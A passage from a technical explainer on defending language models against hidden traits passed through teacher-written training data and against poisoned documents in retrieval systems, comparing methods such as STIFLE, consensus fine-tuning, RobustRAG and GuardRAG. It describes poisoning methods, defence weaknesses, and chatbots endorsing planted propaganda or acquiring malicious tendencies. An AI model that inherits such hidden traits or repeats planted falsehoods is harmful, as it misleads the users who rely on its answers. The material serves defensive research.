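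They also tried a penalty for drifting from the original model, similar to the one that confined the goblin habit to its training prompt. The penalty doesn't require knowing the trait, but it only slowed the learning, and the student still reached 49%.

### Filtering by someone who knows the trait

Gisler and colleagues' experiment suggests that searching a teacher's data for praise of dolphins wouldn't help, though a curator who found out that the teacher loved dolphins would probably try it. The researchers told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved a particular animal, then had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences in many ways. In one version, the sentences were about unrelated subjects such as microscopes. In another, they insulted the animal, for example by calling dolphins vicious bullies.

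An automatic judge scored each paraphrase from 0 to 1 for faithfulness to the original, and the researchers discarded any that scored 0.95 or less. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. For comparison, they trained another copy on paraphrases from a teacher that had not been told to love anything. The table shows how much more often the first copy named the animal as its favorite than the second.

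| Animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences insulting the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 points | +18.1 points |
| Eagle | +11.1 points | +12.8 points |

The dolphin-loving teacher rarely softened the insults it paraphrased, so softening is unlikely to explain the change in the student's preference. The researchers used a second automatic judge to flag softened or reversed insults, then read the flagged paraphrases. They found seven cases for dolphins, about 0.3% of the accepted paraphrases they had checked, and two for eagles. Frequent mentions of dolphins don't explain it either, because insults paraphrased by the neutral teacher caused no significant change.

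That last result also means that thousands of insults did not make the student like dolphins less. Paraphrasing seems to teach a model little about the opinions in the text, so this was a fairly weak test of whether opposing content can block a trait. Gisler and colleagues acknowledge that training a model to express the opposite opinion might work better. They also tested only one model. The effect was small for elephants and wolves and not statistically significant for owls, but for dolphins and eagles, a content filter would have found almost nothing.

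Filters catch the more obvious traces of a bias. When Egan and colleagues had a lion-loving teacher continue lists of people's names, a GPT-4.1 judge removed every Lionel, Leo and Leon, but the preference for lions still passed to the student through the remaining names. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) studied deliberate tampering in *Phantom Transfer* and found that filters given both the target and the method still caught under 6% of the altered samples.

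Knowing the trait is more useful during training. A curator could, for instance, use inoculation prompting or the method in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026). This method measures how a model's predictions change when its prompt asks for the trait, then tracks whether training is moving the student in the same direction. If the student moves outside a narrow range, a penalty pushes it back.

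With Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced two traits that a student had learned from number lists. The rate of malicious answers fell from about 30% to 6%, and the preference for whales fell from 48% to 0.3%. The student learned its number task almost as well as before. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy on that task dropped by about four points in the animal experiments. Someone must name the trait before the method can measure it, and the researchers leave large or unknown sets of traits as an open problem.

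### STIFLE, which needs no named trait

In October 2026, Egan and colleagues introduced STIFLE (Shared Trait Identification From Learned Ensembles), which looks for a trait that nobody has named. It assumes that the teacher's trait affects everything the teacher writes in much the same way, while a skill taught by its data, such as arithmetic, matters a lot for some datasets and hardly at all for others.

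The curator has the teacher write m datasets for different tasks and fine-tunes the same base model separately on each. This gives m weight updates, each the difference between the fine-tuned weights and the original ones:

Δ_j = θ_j − θ_base

Δ̄ is the average of these updates. The scatter matrix S records how much the updates vary around that average:

S = (1 ÷ m) × sum over datasets of (Δ_j − Δ̄)(Δ_j − Δ̄)ᵀ

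STIFLE's estimate of the trait is a direction in the space of weights:

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ ÷ ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

The division only sets the length of û to 1. Multiplying by S⁻¹ changes its direction by shrinking the components along which the updates vary a lot and enlarging those along which they vary little. If the trait and the skill vary independently, this multiplication amounts to dividing each one's mean by its variance.

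Here is a made-up case with four datasets, one trait and one skill. The numbers show how far each update moves the weights in each direction.

| | Trait | Skill |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 0.9 | 3 |
| Dataset B | 1.1 | 3 |
| Dataset C | 0.9 | 7 |
| Dataset D | 1.1 | 7 |
| Mean | 1 | 5 |
| Variance | 0.01 | 4 |
| Mean ÷ variance | 100 | 1.25 |

In the average update, the skill is five times as large as the trait. After the division, the trait has a weight of 100 and the skill only 1.25. If the two directions are perpendicular, û now points almost exactly along the trait.

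Egan and colleagues prove a limit on the error. They define the inconsistency of a direction as

ρ = variance ÷ mean²

which is 0.01 for the trait in this example and 0.16 for the skill. Their theorem states that

share of û pointing away from the trait ≤ (ρ of the trait ÷ ρ of the most consistent skill)² + a small error

where the share refers to squared length. In the example, the limit is (0.01 ÷ 0.16)², or about 0.4%, and the actual share is about 0.02%. The proof covers cases where the skills are at least as large as the trait in the average update. It also makes three assumptions:

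- The trait appears in every update with the same sign, and varies less than any skill does.
- Datasets that teach more of a skill don't also carry more of the trait.
- Whatever is peculiar to one dataset mostly cancels out in the average.

A curator who doesn't know the trait can't check the first two assumptions directly. But they are still much weaker than assuming the curator can describe the trait, and varying the tasks makes the second more likely to hold.

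The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, nine animals and ten tasks. Six tasks were lists of numbers, names, colors, chemical elements, musical instruments or minerals. The others were code, math problems, common-sense questions and news summaries. For each test, the researchers estimated the trait from nine tasks and then tried to remove it from a model trained on the tenth. They used the formula

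new weights = θ_base + Δ − α × (the part of Δ along û)

so that α = 0 leaves the update unchanged and α = 1 removes everything in the estimated direction. In each case they show, some value of α between 0 and 1 removed the animal preference with almost no loss in performance on the task. They had no suitable measure of performance for code.

A curator can identify the subject of the trait by raising α well above 1. At values between about 5 and 8, the models began mentioning the animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. They also named it when asked for their least favorite animal, so the mentions don't show whether the model likes or dislikes it. At larger values, the answers became incoherent.

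STIFLE can search for a hidden trait without the curator knowing what it is, but it always returns some direction, even if the teacher has no hidden trait. If all ten datasets taught the student to write short answers, for example, the direction might represent brevity, which the curator may want to keep. A person therefore has to work out what the direction represents and build a test for that trait before choosing how much to remove.

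The tests also suited the method because the same prompt produced the trait in all ten tasks. Egan and colleagues argue that missing an inconsistent trait would do little harm, since a student wouldn't reliably inherit it. This seems too optimistic, because a teacher might show a political bias only when it writes about elections, or insert security flaws only into code. Either could be serious even if most of the datasets were unaffected. The researchers themselves suggest testing traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as backdoors.

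### How general the effect is

Whether curators need such methods depends on how often subliminal learning happens outside these experiments. Most of the evidence comes from tests of small models' favorite animals, and researchers disagree about which conditions subliminal learning requires.

A shared base model seems to matter most. Liu, Dong and colleagues had three models write number lists while prompted to love owls, then trained each model on each set of lists. They even selected the lists that seemed most likely to affect the model being trained. The table shows how often the trained models chose owls.

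| Teacher | Qwen student | Llama student | Gemma student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 10.4% | 1.0% | 2.1% |
| Llama | 1.0% | 6.8% | 1.5% |
| Gemma | 2.1% | 0.8% | 29.3% |

The contrast was even greater for malicious answers with Qwen, which gave them 45% of the time after training on its own lists but less than 1% of the time after training on another model's.

Hadley and Gultepe tested two explanations for how preferences pass between models through numbers. A model prompted to love cats might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives, and any model could learn from that association. Or the prompt might change the numbers through accidental connections in that model's weights, which another model wouldn't share. The researchers added random noise to the weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. This should have weakened meaningful associations, but preferences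 transferred 1.9 times as strongly in Gemma and 1.3 times as strongly in Llama. Accidental connections therefore probably carry much of the signal.

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) reach a compatible conclusion in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They found that a prompt about loving an animal acts much like adding one fixed set of numbers, a steering vector, to the model's internal activity, and that the student learns a similar vector. A vector taken from one model helped that model predict its own number lists, but a vector taken from another model, OLMo, made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's lists.

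However, *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, by Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), reports related hidden effects that carry over between model families. Unlike those in the owl experiment, these effects came from selecting examples from existing preference data. But they mean a curator can't rule out every hidden trait by using a different base model.

A second dispute is whether the effect depends on the training method. Most of these experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains only a small adapter. The adapter's rank limits how many independent directions it can change in each block of weights. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that animal preferences passed most strongly at an intermediate rank that varied by animal. The preferences faded at higher ranks and disappeared when the researchers trained all the weights. Blank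 and colleagues also found subliminal learning in language models only with low-rank training.

The title of Nief and colleagues' paper still somewhat overstates the case. The theorem doesn't require low-rank training, and Kitkana and Arora's digit network learned without an adapter. Cloud and colleagues got their strongest and most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose training method is not public. A failure in one setup also may not carry over to another. Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1, but Hadley and Gultepe, with different training settings, got Llama 3.1 8B to name the teacher's animal almost every time. The dispute offers little reassurance to a company that fine-tunes with adapters, which is common because it is cheap.

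The effect also depends heavily on whether the test context matches the training context. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, Qwen acquired a preference for wolves while trained with a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. Under the same prompt, it later named wolves in 97.9% of its answers. Under Qwen's usual prompt, the figure was 0.9%, below the original model's 8.9%. Similarly, when Egan and colleagues trained students on step-by-step reasoning, the animal preference was weak until they asked the test questions in the same reasoning format.

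This makes a trait less likely to spread to every use of a model, but also easier to miss, because a curator who tests the student under a different prompt may wrongly conclude that it learned nothing.

### Recording which model wrote the data

If traits pass mainly between models with the same base, a curator could avoid much of the risk by knowing which model produced the data. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking this and testing that model directly for unwanted traits, but they evaluated neither idea.

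Knowing where a dataset came from can substitute, at least in part, for knowing what trait it carries. A curator who learns that a dataset came from an earlier version of the same model can switch to a teacher with a different base, without knowing what was wrong with the first one. Liu, Dong and colleagues' results suggest that this would block most ordinary subliminal learning. However, the curator would have to give up the best available teacher if it shares the student's base.

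The records would also have to exist, but Jewitt and colleagues found that they are usually missing from Hugging Face's metadata. A supplier may not know that a contractor used a chatbot to write its examples. A curator who can get access to the teacher can test it without relying on records, but has to think of the right test. A test for political bias, for example, would not reveal a preference for owls.

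### Combining models trained on different datasets

A curator who buys data for the same task from several suppliers can compare how each dataset changes a model. In *Defense via Consensus*, Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a separate copy of the base model on each supplier's data. The copies then jointly write new answers to the training questions, and a fresh copy of the base model is fine-tuned on those answers.

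As the copies generate text, a rule combines their predictions for each next token (a word or part of a word). If every copy gives a token a higher probability than the base model does, the rule uses the smallest increase, and likewise for decreases. If some copies raise the probability and others lower it, the token keeps its base-model probability. The rule then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

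Suppose the base model gives "panda" a probability of 2%. One supplier's data raises this to 30%, and another's leaves it at 2%. Averaging the two would give 16%, but the consensus rule gives 2% before rescaling. If one dataset raises the probability of "joke" from 1% to 80% and the other raises it to 70%, the rule keeps 70%.

Narang and colleagues tried this with two datasets that both taught Qwen3-8B to end its answers with a joke. Number lists in one dataset also carried a hidden preference for pandas, and number lists in the other carried one for eagles. The final student ended 86% of its answers with a joke, but it named the two animals only about half a percentage point more often than the base model did. This is encouraging because the student learned from text written by two models that had these preferences and were built on the same base model as the student.

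A curator can use the method without knowing the trait or which suppliers are reliable, but must know which supplier each example came from. The method also assumes that more suppliers teach the wanted behavior than teach any single unwanted one. In another experiment, three of four copies had learned to give bad medical advice. With the consensus rule, the student gave bad advice in at most 5% of its answers, because one clean source was enough to block the change.

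A veto can also block something useful. When three of four datasets taught the joke, strict consensus produced no jokes in 128 answers. Requiring only three copies to agree raised the count to 104, but in the medical experiment the looser rule let bad advice into 36 of 80 answers when three copies had learned it. A curator needs some idea of how many suppliers might share the same fault to set the threshold well.

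The researchers built these datasets themselves, so the tests don't show that real suppliers' data would differ enough for consensus to work. Several suppliers might use the same chatbot to write their examples, or one supplier might sell under several names. Consensus would then preserve the chatbot's trait, because every copy would have learned it. STIFLE would have its best chance there, since it needs the trait to be in every dataset. If only one supplier had used the chatbot, STIFLE would probably miss the trait and consensus would probably remove it. A curator choosing between them therefore needs to know which model wrote each dataset, even if nobody knows what is wrong with it.

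## Search and retrieval systems whose sources have been tampered with

Consensus between suppliers works only if the curator has a list of suppliers. A chatbot that searches the web has no list, because anybody can publish a page and the search program may fetch it. A company has the same problem if customers can edit its help pages. In both cases, an outsider can plant poisoned documents, and the curator doesn't know which documents are planted, or whether any are.

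### Russian propaganda in chatbots' answers

In July 2026 the British think tank Demos published a study of the Foundation to Battle Injustice. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reports in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that the foundation presents itself as a human rights group, but was founded in 2021 by Yevgeny Prigozhin, the late leader of the Wagner paramilitary group, and has been sanctioned by the United States and the European Union. The researchers took 50 claims from ten of its articles, including one that Ukraine puts the bodies of dead soldiers into meat products. They then asked five language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral about these claims in English, French and German.

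All five cited the foundation favorably at least once. Of the 3,000 answers (a total given in Miller's *AI Manipulation*), 16.6% repeated the claims uncritically, endorsed them or treated them as a legitimate part of the debate. Another 30.9% discussed the subject without telling the user that a sanctioned organization was involved, and 52% rejected or debunked the claims in some way.

These figures come from questions about claims the foundation had already spread, so they don't show how often ordinary users see its material. The models tested also weren't the companies' best. OpenAI replied that its model, GPT-4.1 mini, had been retired and was available only to developers, not in ChatGPT. Mistral likewise said that the raw model in the study differed from its finished product.

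A test of consumer products the following month had a better result. For *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and two researchers from NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, wrote 30 questions based on recent false stories from Russia, China and Iran. The reporter, Huo, found that popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and did better than search engines, while the AI summaries above search results did worse.

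The foundation should have been an easy case because governments had already named it, so a company could block its website with one line in a filter. This informed defense does not block a new website that nobody has listed. The defenses below are meant to work without such a list.

### Answering from each passage separately

RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, introduced, needs only a limit on the number of bad passages. When all the retrieved passages share one prompt, a single planted one can determine the whole answer, so RobustRAG keeps them apart:

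1. It divides the passages into groups, which can be as small as one passage each.
2. The model answers the question once for each group, without seeing the others.
3. Software extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each keyword.
4. The model writes a final answer from the most common keywords alone.

The third step is needed because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. A second version compares the model's predictions for each next word instead of counting keywords.

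The simplest form is a plain vote. Suppose a search returns ten passages, and the model gives the right answer from seven of them and the same wrong answer from the other three. If a planted passage takes the place of one of the seven, the vote is 6 to 4 and the right answer still wins. If two take their places, the vote is 5 to 5. In general, with a votes for the right answer and b for the wrong one, the right answer survives r replacements if

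a − r > b + r, or r < (a − b) ÷ 2

Each replacement changes the margin by two votes because it removes one from one side and adds one to the other. The number of replacements needed also depends on whether the honest mistakes support the same answer. If the three wrong passages had supported three different answers, the outsider would have needed three replacements to reach a tie (4 to 4) instead of two.

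This limit holds whatever the planted passages contain, even if the outsider knows exactly how the defense works. Xiang and colleagues can therefore calculate, for each question, whether any planted passage could spoil the answer. They mostly considered one bad passage among ten. On a set of questions about recent news, RobustRAG answered up to 71% correctly without an attack, compared with 69% for an ordinary system, and it was guaranteed to answer at least 38% correctly under any attack of the allowed size.

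The limit applies to useful passages. If seven honest passages are about the right subject but only two contain the answer, two planted ones are enough for a tie. Xiang and colleagues point out that even a person couldn't answer reliably from such a collection without other knowledge. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (ISD, 2026) describes earlier ISD research on how propagandists influenced chatbots through "data voids", subjects on which there is little authoritative information. The claim about meat products may well fall in a data void, because few reputable websites would have had any reason to write about it before the foundation did. The foundation's own pages could then easily outnumber the rebuttals.

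### When most honest sources share the bias

A curator can use voting among sources without knowing what the falsehood is, but voting works only if the falsehood is rare. It can therefore protect against a few planted documents, but it makes a bias that most honest sources share harder to correct.

Suppose the delivery company puts its recruiters' old assessments into a collection, and a manager asks whether applicants with career gaps make reliable drivers. Eight of the ten assessments the search returns describe such applicants as a risk, so a majority vote gives the prejudiced answer. If the curator finds out and writes two accurate assessments that replace two of these eight in the search results, the prejudiced assessments still outnumber the others 6 to 4. The curator would have to replace four of the eight to change the answer.

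The voting rule treats an honest correction the same way as an attack, since both are a few documents that disagree with the rest. A model that read all ten assessments together might have mentioned the disagreement. But RobustRAG's keyword count is designed to remove minority answers before the model writes its reply, so the manager would probably never learn that the assessments disagreed.

As in the impossibility theorem for image classifiers, the data alone can't show which documents to trust. If eight of ten documents agree and two contradict them, the two could be lies, or they could be corrections to a bias in the other eight.

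### Looking for the passage with too much influence

Another way to find a planted passage is to measure how strongly each passage affects the answer. *Through the Stealth Lens* (Choudhary, Palumbo and colleagues, 2026) does this using the model's attention weights, internal numbers that roughly indicate how much each word of the output draws on each word of the input. A planted passage that has to outweigh nine genuine ones will usually receive a disproportionately large share of the attention.

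Their filter calculates each passage's share of the attention as a percentage, then the variance of those shares. If the variance is above 26.2, the filter removes the passage with the largest share and recalculates. It stops when the variance falls below 26.2 or it has removed as many passages as the curator allows. With ten passages, an even spread gives a variance of 0. If one passage gets 40% and the other nine split the rest equally, the variance is 100, so the filter removes the top passage. If the top passage gets only 20%, the variance is about 11, so the filter keeps everything.

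The curator has to supply three things:

- Some clean search results, which are needed to set the threshold. Choudhary and colleagues calculated theirs from one dataset and one model, and it worked reasonably well on others.
- Access to the attention weights. For GPT-4o, whose weights are secret, they used the attention of a small open model, Mistral 7B, as a stand-in.
- A limit on the share of bad passages, which must be below half.

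When one passage in ten was planted, the filter raised average accuracy on multiple-choice news questions from 44.4% to 55.7% across five models and two kinds of attack. RobustRAG's keyword version reached 53.9%. Attackers who optimized their passages against the filter succeeded up to 35% of the time, but they needed full access to the model and the other passages, and up to 10,000 seconds (nearly three hours) of computing per question. That computing time limited the test to 20 questions per dataset.

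The filter also assumes that the honest passages agree and that at least two of them contain the right answer. If only one does, that passage may attract most of the attention, and the filter may then remove it.

Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, measure influence without looking inside the model. Their system first trains the search program to rank planted documents lower, which takes labeled examples. It then applies a filter that needs no labels. The model answers once from all five retrieved documents, then five more times with a different document missing each time. Each document's score is

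score = (1 − similarity of the two answers) + 0.5 × drop in uncertainty

where the similarity is between the answers with and without that document. The drop counts only if the model becomes more certain once the document is gone. Suppose removing a document changes the answer so much that the similarity is 0.6, and uncertainty drops by 0.2. The score is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5. A document whose removal changes nothing scores 0. The filter discards the document with the highest score.

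This doesn't work if two planted documents contain the same false claim, because removing either one leaves the other in place and the answer stays the same. Both then score close to 0. Kumar and colleagues call this the main known weakness. They have written software to test a version that removes documents one after another, but they report no results for it.

RAGuard assumes that users' questions are honest, that the correct document is somewhere in the collection, and that only part of the collection is bad. The experiments covered collections with 5% to 30% planted documents, but the filter was tested only at 10% and 30%. At both levels, it stopped every attack that would otherwise have succeeded. The attacks were weak, however, so this result is less impressive than it sounds. With the ordinary search program, the attack success rates correspond to about 7 successes in 69 attempts at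 10% planted documents and about 10 in 190 at 30%.

The second assumption may also be less useful than it appears. In those tests, the correct document was among the five retrieved for only about 26% of questions. For the rest, the correct document was still missing even if the filter removed a false one.

### Treating close agreement as suspicious

GuardRAG, by Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, is aimed at the case that defeats RAGuard's filter, in which several planted documents support each other. Such documents tend to be more alike than honest ones on the same subject. GuardRAG fetches ten documents instead of five, drops near-copies, and sorts the rest into clusters by meaning. Every cluster of three or more gets a score:

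suspicion = relevance to the question × log(number of documents + 1) ÷ spread

The spread is the average distance of a cluster's documents from its center. With natural logarithms, a tight cluster of five documents with a relevance of 0.8 and a spread of 0.2 scores about 7.2. A looser cluster of three documents with a relevance of 0.7 and a spread of 0.5 scores about 1.9. GuardRAG removes the cluster with the highest score, and the model answers from the remaining documents.

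GuardRAG needs no labels or access to the model, but it does need clean documents once, to set a limit on how far apart documents can be and still form a cluster. To set it, Jiao and colleagues used clean search results for 300 questions.

Attacks on Llama 2 13B with RobustRAG succeeded 20% to 33% of the time, depending on the dataset, when three of the ten documents were planted, and 62% to 76% of the time when five were. This is expected when a defense relies on voting, since honest documents can't outnumber planted ones if half are planted. With GuardRAG, attacks never succeeded more than 12% of the time. With GPT-4o, three planted documents were enough to make RobustRAG about as vulnerable as a system with no defense, probably because few of the seven honest documents contained the answer.

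GuardRAG has the opposite weakness to RAGuard, because one or two planted documents are too few to form a cluster that it can remove. It can also remove genuine documents that are very similar, such as a dozen newspapers' rewrites of the same agency report. Jiao and colleagues tested this by adding accurate paraphrases of correct passages to a clean collection. Accuracy fell from 90% to 72% because GuardRAG had removed good evidence. An attacker who could adjust the planted documents using feedback from the filter succeeded 23% of the time, compared with 77% when there was no defense.

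RobustRAG accepts an answer when many passages agree on it, while GuardRAG flags passages that are too similar to each other. Neither method can determine why the passages agree. If a stereotype is common among honest sources that describe it in different words, it will win RobustRAG's vote, and GuardRAG's clustering will not flag it.

### Tracing a bad answer to its source

A curator can also wait for a complaint and work backwards. *Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) mentions several methods for this, including RAGOrigin, which starts from a misleading answer and finds the documents that caused it. But somebody must first notice that the answer is wrong. In the Demos study, a user who received one of the answers that left out the foundation's status would have had little reason to complain.

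Also, tracing identifies documents that influenced an answer, but those documents may be honest, so a person still has to read them. A curator who traces a false answer to one passage and deletes it could easily leave another that works just as well. Dahal and Xiong planted five passages per question in a collection, and 92 of 100 answers then contained the planted falsehood. In 91 of those cases, at least one of the planted passages could produce it on its own.

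The table lists what each method relies on.

| Defense | What the curator must supply | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG | A limit on the number of bad passages | Useful honest passages outnumber planted ones |
| Attention filter | Clean search results, attention weights (or a stand-in model's) and a limit | Honest passages agree, and at least two contain the answer |
| RAGuard's filter | The model's answers and word probabilities | The correct document is in the collection, and planted ones don't support each other |
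| GuardRAG | Clean search results | Planted documents come in groups of three or more and are unusually alike |
| Tracing | An answer known to be wrong | Somebody can recognize the error |

### What attack success rates leave out

Most of the results above are attack success rates, meaning the share of answers in which the planted falsehood appears. Dahal and Xiong's October 2026 study shows how much this measure can leave out. They used 200 questions, half from the Natural Questions dataset and half from HotpotQA, whose questions often require facts from more than one document. For each question, they saved four answers, with and without a defense, from both clean and tampered search results. They held everything else constant, so they could see both what a defense prevented and what it caused.

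The study tested three defenses: its own adaptation of RobustRAG's keyword version, an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence, and TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious passages and then resolves conflicts between the remaining ones and what the model learned in training. Llama 3 8B generated the answers, with five passages per question as input.

With one planted passage on HotpotQA, 60 of 100 answers contained the falsehood when no defense was used. TrustRAG removed it from 20 answers but introduced it into 20 others, so the total was still 60. The keyword vote also left the total unchanged, removing the falsehood from 15 answers and introducing it into 15 others. Counting only the removals would make it look as if TrustRAG had stopped a third of the successful attacks.

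Comparing results under attack with clean results can also mislead. Without a defense, tampering raised the number of answers containing the falsehood from 17 to 60. With TrustRAG, it raised the number from 29 to 60. The increase was smaller, 31 instead of 43, only because more answers contained the falsehood on clean search results when TrustRAG was used.

The count is also unreliable, because an answer can contain a falsehood while rejecting it. Dahal and Xiong read the 20 answers in which TrustRAG had supposedly introduced the falsehood and found that only 6 endorsed it. The other 14 mentioned it while questioning or rejecting the planted evidence. Dahal and Xiong therefore had GPT-4o mini judge whether each answer endorsed the falsehood. For one planted passage, the table shows how many of 100 answers contained the falsehood and how many endorsed it.

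| Defense | HotpotQA: contains it | HotpotQA: endorses it | Natural Questions: contains it | Natural Questions: endorses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 35 | 64 | 42 |
| Keyword vote | 60 | 34 | 42 | 20 |
| Caution prompt | 72 | 61 | 70 | 55 |
| TrustRAG | 60 | 11 | 46 | 7 |

On HotpotQA, TrustRAG looks useless by the first measure but by far the best by the second. The caution prompt made results worse by both measures, which is a reason to worry about relying on a general warning. The keyword vote helped on Natural Questions but hardly at all on HotpotQA, perhaps because a model that reads each passage separately can't combine facts from two of them. Choudhary and colleagues raise the same objection to RobustRAG.

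The judge's labels should be treated with some caution because it was often uncertain, though it agreed with a human checker in 64 of the 69 cases where both gave a definite answer. On a separate set of 200 untampered HotpotQA questions, it gave no definite verdict on whether 147 of TrustRAG's answers were correct. TrustRAG may therefore be avoiding falsehoods partly by giving vague answers. TrustRAG also depends on the model's existing knowledge being correct, so it should help less with recent events or with a prejudice the model shares.

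Detectors that look for unusual patterns in the search scores did even worse than the defenses when the tampering was heavy. At a threshold that flagged 1% of clean results, the best detectors caught 59 of 60 successful attacks on HotpotQA that used one planted passage, but none of the 96 that used five. In those 96 attacks, all five retrieved passages were planted, so none stood out.

The study used few questions and adapted versions of the defenses, so it doesn't show that the original systems perform this badly. An early version of the researchers' software also mistakenly saved only the first line of each keyword-vote answer. This made the vote look far better than it was, because only 23 answers appeared to contain the falsehood when 60 did.

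But the results do affect how to interpret the earlier scores. The attention filter's and GuardRAG's success rates also count any answer that contains the falsehood. In one of GuardRAG's tests with GPT-5, 13% of answers contained the false phrase and 99% contained the correct one, so at least 12% contained both, and some of those probably rejected the falsehood. RAGuard doesn't report how many final answers were correct, so its defense could have introduced new errors despite its perfect score. RobustRAG's guarantee of 38% is less affected by this problem because it counts correct answers, but it holds only for a small number of bad passages.

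The Demos researchers avoided much of the difficulty by sorting answers by how they treated a claim. They found that 52% of answers rejected or debunked the propaganda. An answer that debunks the story about meat products has to mention it, so a simple search for the claim could have counted many of these answers as successes for the propagandists.
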